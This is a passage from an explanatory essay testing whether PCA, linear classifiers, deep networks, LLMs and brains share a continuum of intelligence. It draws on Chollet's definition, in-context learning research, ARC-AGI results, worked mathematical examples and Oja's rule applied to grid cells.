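PCA accepts an even wider range of inputs. It works on any table of numbers, whether the rows are photographs, exam results or measurements of flowers, and it adapts to each without being redesigned, by finding the directions along which the data vary most. It might therefore seem fairly intelligent under a definition that emphasises adapting to new data.

PCA adapts in only one way, however. It relies on the assumption that a few straight directions with large variation will summarise the data well. It learns a good summary from modest amounts of data when that assumption holds, but more data doesn't help when it fails. For example, if points lie evenly around a circle, one number (the angle) is enough to locate each of them. But the points vary equally in every direction, so PCA has no basis for choosing one direction over another and can't find the angle.

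Every learner needs assumptions. Chollet cites the No Free Lunch theorem, which implies that no method beats any other when averaged over every possible problem. So having an assumption doesn't disqualify PCA, but it would still score low on his formula. Finding the main directions of a given table is a solved mathematical problem, like sorting a list, and involves no generalisation. Applying those directions to new rows involves some uncertainty, but this is local generalisation at best. Most of the solution was also built into the method before it was given any data.

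It seems fair to call PCA a learner that accepts a very wide range of data but can learn only one kind of thing from it. Its scope is wide if we count the subjects it can handle, since it can summarise tables about almost anything, but not if we count the tasks of classifying, predicting and planning, since PCA alone learns none of them.

### Learning with fixed weights

The distinction between the learner and its product is clear in an ordinary image classifier but less clear in LLMs. An LLM can translate a French word into English after seeing a few other French words paired with their translations. This is in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its input. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it as adaptation by a fixed network, where only temporary internal values change as the network processes the prompt.

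This is hard to test on LLMs because they have been trained on so much text. A model that completes the list of translations may have learnt the task from the examples or recognised a task it already knew. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* by training a transformer, the type of network behind LLMs, on invented arithmetic instead of text.

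Each prompt was based on a hidden linear function, like the holiday rule but with 20 inputs and no threshold. The researchers drew the function's weights at random, computed the right answers for a series of random inputs, and trained the network to predict each answer from the examples before it. Training covered 32 million different functions over 500,000 steps. The researchers then fixed the network's parameters and gave it prompts based on new functions.

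On a scale where always answering zero has an error of 1, the frozen network had an error of 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. Least squares, the standard method of fitting such functions, reaches zero error at 20 examples, the fewest that can determine 20 weights. Memory can't explain the network's result, because even if it had stored all 32 million functions and picked the best match for each prompt, its error would have been about 0.2. A network trained on only 10,000 functions did about as well, although the best match among them would have given an error of around 0.5.

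Garg and colleagues trained other networks on more complicated rules. One learnt to fit small decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. Given 100 examples, it had an error of 0.12, compared with 0.62 for XGBoost, a widely used program for fitting decision trees. The network had an advantage because it had been trained on trees of exactly this kind.

A paper by von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, suggests how a fixed network could do this. Gradient descent is the name for the step-by-step adjustment of weights that trained the holiday rule. Starting from weights of zero, one such step on N examples changes the prediction for a new input x to

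prediction = (η/N) × Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

where xᵢ and yᵢ are the inputs and answer of each example, η is the size of the step, and xᵢ · x multiplies the two sets of inputs together, item by item, and adds the products. In other words, the prediction is a sum of the examples' answers, each weighted by how closely that example matches the new input. A transformer's attention layers also compare items in the prompt and add up values according to the match, so a simplified attention layer can carry out the step exactly.

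For example, the rule "double it" might be shown by two examples, where 1 gives 2 and 2 gives 4. For an input of 3 and η = 0.4, the formula gives 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6, which is right. Nothing in the layer has changed, and the "learnt" weight of 2 exists only implicitly, in the way the examples combine.

Von Oswald and colleagues first worked out by hand which weights would make a layer perform one step of gradient descent. They then trained single layers on random linear functions, and these matched the gradient descent step almost perfectly, including on inputs of a different size from those in training. Their layers omit a normalising step that standard transformers use, and they expect their account to explain only part of how in-context learning works.

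### How far the learning extends

The trained networks don't fit every linear function, as they would if they had learnt the general method of least squares. When Garg and colleagues made the inputs three times larger than in training, the error after 40 examples rose from 0.0006 to 0.58. Tripling the hidden weights raised it only to 0.028. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) showed mathematically that a simplified transformer has the same weakness. It can handle some changes in the task but fails when the inputs in the prompt follow a different distribution from those in training. Varying the input distribution during training doesn't fix this.

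A network's ability to learn new tasks depends a great deal on how varied its training was. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) treated each linear function as a direction in a ten-dimensional space. They trained some networks on functions within a narrow cone of directions and others on wider cones, up to the whole space. If the cone reached less than about 120 degrees from its centre, the network could learn new functions inside the cone but did badly outside it. Above about 120 degrees, it learnt functions in every direction about equally well, including directions it had never trained on. When the answers were noisy, the change came at about 135 degrees.

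The narrowly trained networks had an advantage too. Given only a few examples of a function inside their cone, they predicted better than least squares, because they had in effect ruled out most other functions in advance. This is about as clean a case of a learner with a small scope as one could ask for. Within its scope it learns from fewer examples than the general method, and outside that scope it learns badly. (Chollet's formula would charge it for the advance knowledge.)

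Some networks that seem to learn a new task are only identifying one they were trained on. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained small transformers on sequences in which each symbol depends only on the one before. The sequences came from a fixed set of sources, each with its own probabilities. A network can identify which known source produced a sequence and recall its probabilities, or it can count which symbol tends to follow which in that sequence. Only counting works for a source the network was not trained on. With few sources, networks ended up recalling, and with many they switched abruptly to counting. With an intermediate number, some learnt to count first and later switched to recalling. They traced the two strategies to different circuits inside the network.

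Researchers have not settled whether trained transformers run a standard learning method. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task*, a 2026 paper, constructs a transformer that computes the exact least-squares answer, which shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) warns that conclusions from simplified models may not carry over to standard transformers. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) reports evidence that transformers fail under shifts in the prompts that least squares would handle, and that their behaviour instead reflects the training data.

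The mechanism matters less than the behaviour for distinguishing a learner from a product. The frozen transformer gets better at a function as it is given more examples, even for functions that were not in its training data. Chollet could still call it a product, because he allows a trained program to have a working memory and adapt to new situations within its task. Whether the network is a skilled program or a learner depends on whether "fit a linear function to some examples" counts as one task or every function counts as a separate task. The same problem came up earlier in deciding how many tasks a classifier performs.

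So fixed weights alone are a poor reason to deny that a system learns. A more informative test is whether what the system has already seen changes how it handles later inputs. An ordinary image classifier fails this test because it gives the thousandth photograph the same label it would have given if that photograph had come first. An LLM passes the test within a single prompt, but it loses what it learned when the prompt is gone, unless something outside the network stores it.

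### ARC-AGI

Chollet designed a test to go with his definition, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI. Each task shows an average of 3.3 pairs of coloured grids, in which a hidden rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The rule might be to complete a symmetrical pattern or move one shape until it touches another. The test-taker then gets a new input grid and has three attempts to draw the output grid exactly. The original version had 400 training tasks and 600 evaluation tasks, 200 of them private so that developers couldn't prepare for them.

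The tasks avoid language and other acquired knowledge, and require only some grasp of objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry, which Chollet takes to be inborn. He reported that a typical person could solve most of the evaluation tasks without practice.

AI systems have caught up on this version. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, verified a score of 97.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. The foundation's newer test, ARC-AGI-3, uses interactive environments, all of which people can solve. When it released the test in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and in September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness.

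A harness is the software that passes a model each observation from a test and manages what the model keeps in view. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a score of 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which the foundation treats as the fair basis for comparing models. The 99.9% score came from a second harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing context. OpenAI says Astra "saturates" the test. The Next Web replied in a headline that the 99.9% score "came from a harness, not the model", and the foundation says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI.

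Both figures are valid, but they measure different systems. If context management helps Astra with any long task, there is a good case for counting it as part of the system, much as we count a person's memory. If someone had tuned it to these environments, some of the credit would belong to the developers. This distinction is central to Chollet's framework, since he wants tests that neither the system nor its developers could have prepared for.

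Even an undisputed ARC-AGI score would not measure intelligence as Chollet's formula defines it, because the benchmark reports the share of tasks solved without dividing by priors or experience. Chollet wrote that systems with more built-in knowledge than the test assumes shouldn't take it, and an LLM has read far more than any person. The recent scores are strong evidence that AI systems can solve unfamiliar puzzles, but they don't show that these systems learn as efficiently as people do.

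### Knowledge and achievement

Psychologists have long drawn a similar distinction between fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems, and crystallised intelligence, which is what a person has acquired through experience, such as vocabulary. Chollet traces the distinction to Raymond Cattell's 1971 theory. He thinks tests of general AI should leave out crystallised abilities because they are hard to tell apart from skills.

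Gignac and Szodorai (2024) apply a similar standard to machines. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, by Ilić and Gignac, reports that they define artificial intelligence as a system's maximal capacity to complete a novel standardised task, and suggest that current LLMs may show only "artificial achievement". The comparison is with a pupil who does well in a school examination by having studied the material, without working out anything new. On this account, an image classifier has achievement in one subject.

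High scores across many subjects don't establish that a model is intelligent. Ilić and Gignac compared 591 LLMs on 12 tests and found that models which did well on one tended to do well on the others. People's scores show the same pattern, which psychologists summarise as a general factor of intelligence. But a model might also do better on everything simply because it was trained on more text, and Ilić and Gignac leave open whether they had found intelligence or achievement. Their data date from March 2024 and don't cover later models.

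The psychologists' scheme fits the scope view better than Chollet's does. Vocabulary is a standard part of intelligence tests, although knowing a word involves no learning at the time of the test. If crystallised ability is a kind of intelligence, a trained classifier might have a little of it, over a very small scope. But people acquire their vocabulary by their own learning, so a vocabulary test also gives indirect evidence of how well they learn, whereas a classifier's accuracy gives evidence of how well its training program learns.

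### People who stop learning

Chollet's definition of intelligence is compatible with the common-sense view that people don't stop being intelligent when they stop learning, because it concerns the ability to learn, which a person can have without using. A retired judge who never takes up another subject can still be very intelligent by this definition.

Someone who can no longer form lasting memories is a harder case. Suppose he can still follow a conversation, find his way out of an unfamiliar building and work out the rules of a card game as he watches it, but remembers none of it the next day. Most of us would call him intelligent. A definition that required permanent learning would wrongly exclude him, just as it would wrongly exclude in-context learning. But he still adapts from minute to minute, so his case counts against requiring permanent learning more than it counts against Chollet's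 definition.

A radiologist would resemble a trained classifier if she still read X-rays as accurately as ever but could no longer take in a correction, follow an unfamiliar question or adjust to a new machine. Some people would say that she is still intelligent about X-rays, and others that she has kept only a skill she once used her intelligence to acquire. Her performance on X-rays couldn't settle the disagreement, because both sides already agree on how well she reads them.

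## What PCA, linear classifiers, deep networks and language models have in common

The scope view's second premise puts linear classifiers, PCA, image networks, LLMs and brains on one continuum. For the four artificial systems, this is partly a claim about mathematics, which small examples can test. Their calculations are closely related, and in some cases identical, but showing that the systems share an ability requires a further argument.

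### PCA by hand

Suppose a class takes exams in maths and physics, and a teacher writes down how far each pupil's marks lie above or below the class average. Marks vary equally in the two subjects, and pupils who do well in one tend to do well in the other. A covariance matrix summarises this:

| | Maths | Physics |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 2 | 1 |
| Physics | 1 | 2 |

Each 2 is a variance, the average squared difference from the class average in that subject. Each 1 is the covariance, the average product of a pupil's differences from the class average in the two subjects. It would be zero if the marks in the two subjects were unrelated.

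PCA finds eigenvectors, the directions that the matrix stretches without turning. Multiplying the matrix by (1, 1) gives (2 + 1, 1 + 2) = (3, 3), which is three times as long and points the same way. Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (2 − 1, 1 − 2) = (1, −1), which is unchanged. The multipliers, 3 and 1, are the eigenvalues, and each equals the variance of the marks along its direction. The total variance is 4, so the first direction accounts for 75% of it. Scaled to length 1, that direction is (1, 1)/√2.

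A pupil who is 3 marks above average in maths and 1 above in physics is at (3 + 1)/√2 = 2.83 along the first direction. Converting that number back into marks puts her 2 above average in each subject. PCA keeps her general level but loses the fact that she is better at maths.

A pupil's position on the first principal component is a weighted sum of her marks, and a linear classifier also starts with a weighted sum. PCA's weights are set to capture the most variation, while a classifier's are set to separate classes, so the directions along which data vary most may be useless for a particular task. For example, a classifier that picks out pupils who are better at maths than at physics needs weights of 1 and −1, which is the direction that PCA ranked last. The first component gives the same 2.83 to a pupil with marks of (3, 1) and one with marks of (1, 3), so no classifier that receives only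 this number can tell them apart.

### PCA as a neural network

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow hidden layer. A linear autoencoder does this using only weighted sums. For the two exam marks, its single hidden unit could compute their average, 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2, and its output layer could copy that number twice to give (2, 2), the same answer as PCA.

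The agreement is expected because PCA reconstructs data with the least total squared error of any linear method, as Plaut (2018) notes in *From Principal Subspaces to Principal Components with Linear Autoencoders*. Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, proved that the error of a linear autoencoder has only one minimum, where the network projects its input onto the space that PCA finds. Every other point where the error levels off is a saddle point, from which some change in the weights would still lower the error. Training could in theory get stuck at a saddle point, but Baldi and Hornik thought this unlikely in practice. In the exam example, the average squared error is 1 at the minimum, which is the variance that the network leaves out. It is 3 at one of the saddle points, because the network keeps the wrong direction there.

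This result determines the space but not the individual weights. The hidden unit could double its sum and the output layer could halve its weights without changing the output. With several hidden units, the network can mix the principal directions and still reconstruct the data equally well. Kunin and colleagues (2019) proved in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* that a penalty on large weights removes most of this freedom and makes the network learn the directions themselves.

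Baldi and Hornik's theorem also covers prediction. When the network predicts something other than its own input, its best solution is an ordinary least-squares regression followed by a projection of the predictions onto their main directions. This reduces to PCA when the target is the input, and to plain regression when the hidden layer is wide enough that nothing needs compressing. The same network can therefore do both PCA and linear regression, which is about as strong a link between them as the scope view could require.

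The theorem also helps with the earlier doubt about whether PCA recognises anything. Baldi and Hornik show that the network's error on a new case is exactly the distance of that case from the space it has learnt. A pupil with marks of (3, 3) lies on the line and has no error. The network reconstructs marks of (4, −4) as (0, 0), a squared error of 32, compared with an average of 1. With a threshold on the error, PCA can detect unusual pupils and recognise new cases that resemble the old ones, although somebody has to decide how much resemblance is enough.

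### The last layer

A linear classifier is a neural network with one layer. artint.info's *Feedforward Neural Networks* calls the step after a layer's weighted sums the activation function. In the holiday rule, the activation function was the formula that turned the score into a probability.

When there are more than two labels, the network computes one score for each and converts the scores to probabilities with a formula called softmax:

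probability of label i = e^(score i) ÷ the sum of e^(score) over all the labels

For example, softmax turns scores of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. It preserves their order, so the label with the highest weighted sum always gets the highest probability.

An image network also ends in a linear classifier. artint.info describes a small one for MNIST, a collection of 70,000 grey images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. The network has 784 inputs, a hidden layer of 512 units and ten outputs. After five passes through the 60,000 training images, it labelled 97.0% of the 10,000 test images correctly. Its last layer takes the 512 hidden units as inputs instead of the pixels. That layer contains 5,130 of the network's 407,050 adjustable numbers, and the other 401,920 are used to compute the features. A linear classifier on the pixels alone would have 7,850 adjustable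 numbers.

An LLM has a much larger set of labels. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes its output as a probability for every possible next token, where a token is a word or part of one. The network turns the text into a list of numbers, h. Its last layer multiplies h by a separate set of weights for each token in the vocabulary and applies softmax to the results.

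Jurafsky and Martin show how to use this for classification. To find out whether a sentence expresses a positive opinion, one can ask the model to complete "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" and compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative". Both probabilities have the same denominator, so "positive" comes out ahead exactly when

(weights for "positive" − weights for "negative") · h > 0

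where the dot means multiplying item by item and adding the products. This is a linear classifier in the strict sense, with the same form as the holiday rule. The holiday rule's inputs were five facts that a person had written down, whereas the LLM computes h from the text through all its earlier layers.

### Word vectors

A language model first turns words into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for them. Word2vec, a program from 2013, learns embeddings and does little else. Its training raises the dot product of two words' embeddings when the words often appear near each other and lowers it for words paired at random. Nobody gives it definitions, but if you take the embedding for "king", subtract "man" and add "woman", the nearest embedding is often "queen".

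Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 that word2vec is implicitly factorising a table. The table has a row and a column for every word, and each entry measures how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict:

PMI = log [ P(both words) ÷ (P(first word) × P(second word)) ]

PMI stands for pointwise mutual information. Factorising the table means finding a short list of numbers for each word so that the product of any two words' lists reproduces the table's entry for that pair.

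An exact match requires longer lists than anyone uses. In experiments by Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, there were 10,000 words and only 200 numbers for each, so training had to leave out most of the table. Levy and Goldberg's result doesn't say which part it keeps. Karkada and colleagues worked this out for a slightly simplified form of word2vec, which factorises a different table:

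M = [ P(both) − P(first) × P(second) ] ÷ ½ [ P(both) + P(first) × P(second) ]

Suppose two words would co-occur by chance in 0.0001 of cases but actually co-occur in 0.0004. Their PMI, using natural logarithms, is 1.39, and their entry in M is 1.2. The tables differ most for pairs of words that never co-occur, where PMI is minus infinity but M is −2.

The best embeddings are the eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue. PCA does the same calculation on a covariance matrix. Training finds these directions one at a time, starting with the largest eigenvalue, and a direction with twice the eigenvalue takes roughly half as long to learn. In a model trained on two billion tokens of Wikipedia, the first three directions corresponded to biography, government and geography. By the hundredth direction, the nearest words had no obvious theme.

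Karkada and colleagues tested the embeddings on a standard set of analogies.

| Method | Analogies completed correctly |
|---|---|
| Word2vec | 68.0% |
| Simplified word2vec | 65.1% |
| Factorising M directly | 66.3% |
| Factorising PMI, with negative entries set to zero | 50.6% |
| Factorising PMI | 8.4% |

Directly factorising the matrix M almost matches word2vec, and building and factorising M took about ten minutes on one graphics card. This is probably the best mathematical evidence for the continuum. The method is a close relative of PCA, yet it completes analogies, which looks like a small piece of verbal intelligence. Tests for people include both analogies and vocabulary.

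Word2vec is very different from an LLM, however. It gives "bank" the same numbers in a sentence about rivers as in one about money, while an LLM's later layers adjust them to the sentence. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends the factorisation idea to next-token prediction and describes concepts as principal components of the statistics of the training data. It uses a simplified model with tractable equations, so it explains how such structure could arise in an LLM but not how much of an LLM's ability the structure accounts for.

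### What a hidden layer adds

The links so far mostly involve linear calculations, which can't produce exclusive-or, the rule "one or the other but not both". For two inputs that are each 0 or 1, a linear classifier gives each case a score of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. The scores for (1, 0) and (0, 1) add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b, and so do the scores for (0, 0) and (1, 1). Exclusive-or requires the first two scores to be above zero and the other two to be at or below it, but then the two sums couldn't be equal. A linear classifier therefore gets at least one of the four cases wrong, whatever its weights.

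Adding more linear layers doesn't help, since together they are equivalent to one, although *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) points out that the extra layers greatly change how the network learns. Two hidden units with a non-linear step are enough:

h1 = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h2 = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

output = h1 − 2 × h2

| x₁ | x₂ | h1 | h2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
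| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Cinar and Gaussier (2017), in *Multilayer Perceptrons (MLP)*, take this example from the textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville. The output is still a weighted sum, so the last layer is still a linear classifier. It succeeds because the hidden units move both cases that should give 1 to the same point, which a straight line can separate from the other two cases. *Breaking Through*, a textbook chapter on networks with several layers, treats this change of coordinates as the principle behind all of deep learning. It adds that one hidden layer can compute parity, which is whether the number of 1s is odd, for any number of inputs. For three inputs, the sums for h1 and h2 include all three, and 2 × max(0, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) is added to the output.

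Weights chosen by hand prove only that a suitable network exists. Training still has to find one. In an example from artint.info, a network with two hidden units learnt a related function, "if x then y, else z", which no linear classifier can represent either. It learnt the function to within 1% after 10,000 passes through the eight possible cases. Its weights, such as 2.47 and −2.74, were not the neat numbers a person would choose, and another run might have found quite different ones.

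Exclusive-or also shows how a smooth change in a network can produce a sudden change in ability. Suppose we gradually lower the weight on h2 from 0 to −2. The output for (1, 1) falls from 2 to 0, and the other three outputs stay the same. If an output above 0.5 counts as "yes", the network gets three cases right until the weight reaches −1.5, and all four from then on. So even if there is a continuum of networks from PCA to an LLM, their abilities needn't change gradually along it.

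### Fixed and learnt features

A linear classifier can also solve exclusive-or if a person gives it a third input, the product of the first two. It can then use the score x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂. The product is a fixed feature, meaning that someone chose it before training began, whereas the hidden units of a trained network are learnt features, because training shapes them.

The classifier computes the same function in both cases, but the person who thought of the product did the hard part. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville write in *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of their textbook, that the advantage of learning features is that the designer needs to find only the right general family of functions, and training finds the particular one. A classifier with fixed features is limited in scope to what its designer anticipated, while the same feature-learning program can find edges in photographs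 and spellings in text.

Some deep networks, though, behave almost exactly like linear models on fixed features. A tiny network that computes f(x) = a × b × x, with both weights starting at 1, shows how. If training moves each weight to 1.1, the output becomes 1.21x. Assuming that each weight's effect stays as it was at the start gives x + 0.1x + 0.1x = 1.2x, which is nearly right. If training moves both weights to 2, the output is 4x, but the same assumption gives 3x.

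For a network with any number of weights, the assumption is that

f(x) after training ≈ f(x) at the start + Σ (effect of weight i at the start) × (change in weight i)

The "effect" of a weight is the derivative of the output with respect to that weight, and it depends on the input x. These derivatives act as fixed features, and training only adjusts how much of each is used. According to neural tangent kernel theory, very wide networks with suitably scaled starting weights stay close to this linear approximation throughout training, because they have so many weights that small changes to each can add up to a large change in the output. The kernel measures the similarity between two inputs by multiplying their corresponding features and adding up the products. In the limit of infinite width, it stays constant during training.

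The claim that deep learning is a linear method on a larger scale would be almost literally true for a network of this kind, but the theory applies only while the weights stay near their starting values. *Free Dynamics of Feature Learning Processes* (2022) studies the case just outside that range. It fits a linear last layer to features from a network whose weights have moved a little from a reference point, and examines whether learning brings the features closer to the signal than the initial random features were. If it does, learning has improved the features themselves as well as the way the last layer combines them.

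Learnt features do not distinguish deep networks from PCA, because PCA's directions also come from the data. Karkada and colleagues give two working criteria for feature learning: the weights move well away from their starting values, and they come to pick out the parts of the data relevant to the target. Word2vec meets both without a non-linear hidden layer.

The more important difference is between linear and non-linear features. Take three quantities that are each 1 or −1, where the third is the product of the first two. This is exclusive-or again, with 1 and −1 in place of 0 and 1. If the four possible combinations are equally common, every pair of quantities is uncorrelated and all three have the same variance. The covariance matrix then has no structure for PCA to pick out, even though any two of the quantities determine the third. *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear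 autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (2026) analyses data with a similar hidden direction. A linear autoencoder learns the direction of greatest variance but nothing about the hidden one, however much data it gets, whereas a non-linear autoencoder can learn the hidden direction.

### More steps, and text as memory

A network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function over a limited range if the layer is wide enough. Further layers can still be useful because, according to artint.info, the width required may be prohibitive.

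The exclusive-or network shows how many fewer hidden units a deep network can need than a shallow one. Let s = x₁ + x₂ take any value from 0 to 2. The output rises from 0 to 1 as s goes from 0 to 1, and then falls back to 0. Doubling this output and feeding it into a second copy of the network gives an output that rises and falls twice. Twenty copies chained this way use 40 hidden units and produce a zigzag with 2²⁰ straight pieces, just over a million. A single hidden layer would need more than a million units to draw the same zigzag, because each unit can add only one bend. This is a difference of degree, but one this large can determine whether anyone can build the system.

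LLMs can also take more steps by generating more tokens. A model has a fixed number of layers, so it does a limited amount of calculation for each token, but each token it generates becomes part of the input for the next. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a model asked who wrote *The Origin of Species* first generates "Charles", and with "Charles" in the input, "Darwin" is the most probable next word. A model can also write down an intermediate result and use it later, as a person does with pencil and paper.

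To compute the parity of a 1,000-bit string, the one-layer method above needs 1,000 hidden units, one for each input. The two-unit exclusive-or network, by contrast, can handle a string of any length without changing its weights if it writes down a running answer and reads it back with the next bit. For the string 1, 0, 1, 1, the running answers are 1, 1, 0 and 1. An LLM could in principle do the same by writing out its working, until the text became too long for it to read.

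Applying PCA's linear projection again to its own output changes nothing. The marks (3, 1) become (2, 2), and projecting (2, 2) gives (2, 2) again. By contrast, a non-linear step that uses its earlier results can carry out a calculation of any length. This difference seems to be the sharpest break in the supposed continuum.

The two-unit network with a running answer is on the same side of the break as an LLM but can only compute parity, so the break doesn't separate narrow systems from general ones. An ordinary image network is non-linear and has learnt features and several layers, but it labels each photograph in one pass and has no working memory. These mathematical differences explain much of what separates an LLM from PCA, but we can't infer from them how many tasks a given system can perform.

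### From shared mathematics to shared ability

The scope view requires all these systems to share an ability, but the only similarity shown so far is a form of calculation, in which each system minimises a quantity. Many things that nobody considers intelligent also do this, such as a soap film, which settles into the shape with the least area. One could even build a mechanical version of PCA by plotting the pupils' marks on a board, pinning a straight rod at the class average so that it can turn, and joining each point to the rod with an ideal spring whose end can slide along the rod. The rod would come to rest where the total squared length of the springs is smallest, which is along the first principal direction. If finding that direction counts as a small amount of intelligence, then the rod and springs are slightly intelligent too.

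A defender could accept this, or reply that the rod doesn't go on to handle new cases. That reply is reasonable, but it is no longer an argument from shared mathematics, because it depends on what the system can do.

Systems with the same mathematical form can also differ greatly in ability. The digit network had 407,050 adjustable numbers in the same arrangement before and after training, but before training it would have labelled only about one digit in ten correctly, by luck. Word embeddings are a less extreme example. Two sets were both made by factorising a table of word co-occurrences, and both tables came from the same text, but one set completes 66.3% of analogies and the other 8.4%.

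The same ability can come from different forms as well. *Linear Regression and Classification* has a linear classifier that predicts whether someone will read an article, from whether it is short, whether it is new and whether the reader knows the author:

score = −8 + 7 × short + 3 × new + 3 × known

The score is above zero only for articles that are short and also either new or by a known author. A decision tree learns exactly the same rule from the same data without adding up weights. Ranking the two systems by their mathematics would therefore separate them even though they always classify articles the same way.

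Downes's comparison of intelligence with flight has a similar problem. The same aerodynamic laws apply to birds, planes, drones and falling bricks, so being subject to them doesn't show that something can fly. We group birds, planes and drones together because we have seen them fly, and aerodynamics then explains how they do it. Likewise, once tests have shown that several systems have an ability, shared mathematics can help explain it.

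Mathematical proofs establish what systems can't do more firmly than what they can do. For example, a proof shows that no linear classifier can compute exclusive-or, however much training data it has. Such results put firm limits on a system's scope, but they rarely establish how much it can do within those limits, since a large network can represent both good and bad classifiers.

The second premise is true if it means that all four artificial systems fit weighted sums to data, but the rod and springs nearly do that too. If it means that all four recognise patterns well enough to handle new cases, each has to be tested on new cases. The shared formula does not show that PCA has some intelligence. For the same reason, calling LLMs "just" linear algebra or curve fitting, as people sometimes do, does not show that they lack intelligence, because it only describes how they calculate.

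## Whether brains belong on the same continuum

Brains recognise patterns and handle new cases, but they may not do so in anything like the way PCA or an image network does. People who place brains on the same continuum as these systems may mean that some brain circuits carry out calculations such as PCA, that trained networks predict brain activity, or that the whole brain is a pattern recogniser. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a brain could contain a PCA circuit and a visual cortex that resembles an image network while also doing many things of another kind.

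### A model neuron that does PCA

In 1982 the Finnish computer scientist Erkki Oja described a model neuron whose connections settle on the first principal component of its inputs. The neuron's output, y, is a weighted sum of its inputs. After each set of inputs, the weights change by

weight change = η · y · (x − y · w)

where x is the list of inputs, w is the list of weights and η is a small number that sets the speed of learning.

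The rule expands into two terms. The first, η · y · x, is Hebb's rule, the older idea that a connection strengthens when its input and the neuron's output are active together. Alone, this term would make the weights grow forever, because stronger weights give a larger output, which strengthens them again. The second term, −η · y² · w, shrinks every weight, and shrinks it more when the output is large.

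Averaging the change over many inputs whose mean is zero shows where the weights end up. The average of y · x is Cw, where C is the covariance matrix, and the average of y² is V, the variance of the output. The average change is therefore η(Cw − Vw), and the weights stop changing when Cw = Vw, which makes w an eigenvector of C.

The exam marks used earlier to explain PCA had eigenvectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues 3 and 1. Suppose a neuron starts with weights (1, 0), so it responds only to maths. Then Cw is (2, 1) and V is 2, so the average change is η × (0, 1) and the weight for physics grows. The weights end up at about (0.71, 0.71), the first principal direction. They would also stay at (0.71, −0.71) if nothing disturbed them, but even the slightest shift towards (1, 1) would grow, because (1, 1) has the larger eigenvalue.

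Oja's rule interests neuroscientists because each connection can adjust using only its own input, its own weight and the neuron's output, without anything computing a covariance matrix. Real connections strengthen and weaken with activity, but nobody has directly observed Oja's rule at work in a living circuit, so the rule shows only that a neuron could do PCA.

### PCA and grid cells

The best-developed example concerns navigation. A place cell in a rat's hippocampus fires when the rat is in one particular spot. A grid cell, in a neighbouring region, fires at many spots, which form a hexagonal lattice across the floor. Dordek, Soudry and colleagues (2016), in *Extracting grid cell characteristics from place cell inputs*, asked whether PCA could turn place-cell signals into grid-cell signals.

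They simulated an animal wandering at random around a square arena, with 625 artificial place cells feeding one output neuron that learnt by Oja's rule. The output neuron developed a regular square pattern, and ordinary PCA on the same data also produced squares. Hexagons appeared when the researchers stopped the weights from falling below zero. They chose this restriction because most connections from the hippocampus to the grid-cell region are excitatory. Over about 1,500 simulations, the patterns averaged 1.07 with the restriction and 0.30 without it on a standard measure of how hexagonal a pattern is.

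The inputs also had to average zero. Simple place cells, which are active in one spot and silent elsewhere, didn't produce hexagons. The researchers had to feed in changes in activity over time, or surround each active spot with a ring of negative activity.

All of this is simulated, including the place cells. The model is based on measurements from other laboratories, which found that grid cells disappear when place cells are inactivated and that place cells develop first. Real grid cells come in groups with different spacings, and the ratio between the spacings of neighbouring groups is about 1.42, close to the 1.4 in the simulation. But the simulation produced only two groups, while animals have at least five, and it predicts evenly spread grid orientations, while experiments find a peak at 7.5 degrees.

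Plain PCA gives the wrong pattern, so this is evidence for a variant of PCA. That variant is much harder to compute, and no known fast method always finds the exact answer. A grid pattern also isn't specific to PCA. In *Slowness and Sparseness Lead to Place, Head-Direction, and Spatial-View Cells*, Franzius, Sprekeler and Wiskott (2007) got a grid-like code for position from a different method, which looks for features that change slowly as a simulated animal moves. Brains plausibly contain circuits of this general sort, but a brain with a PCA-like component need not be a larger version of PCA.

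### Image networks and the monkey visual cortex

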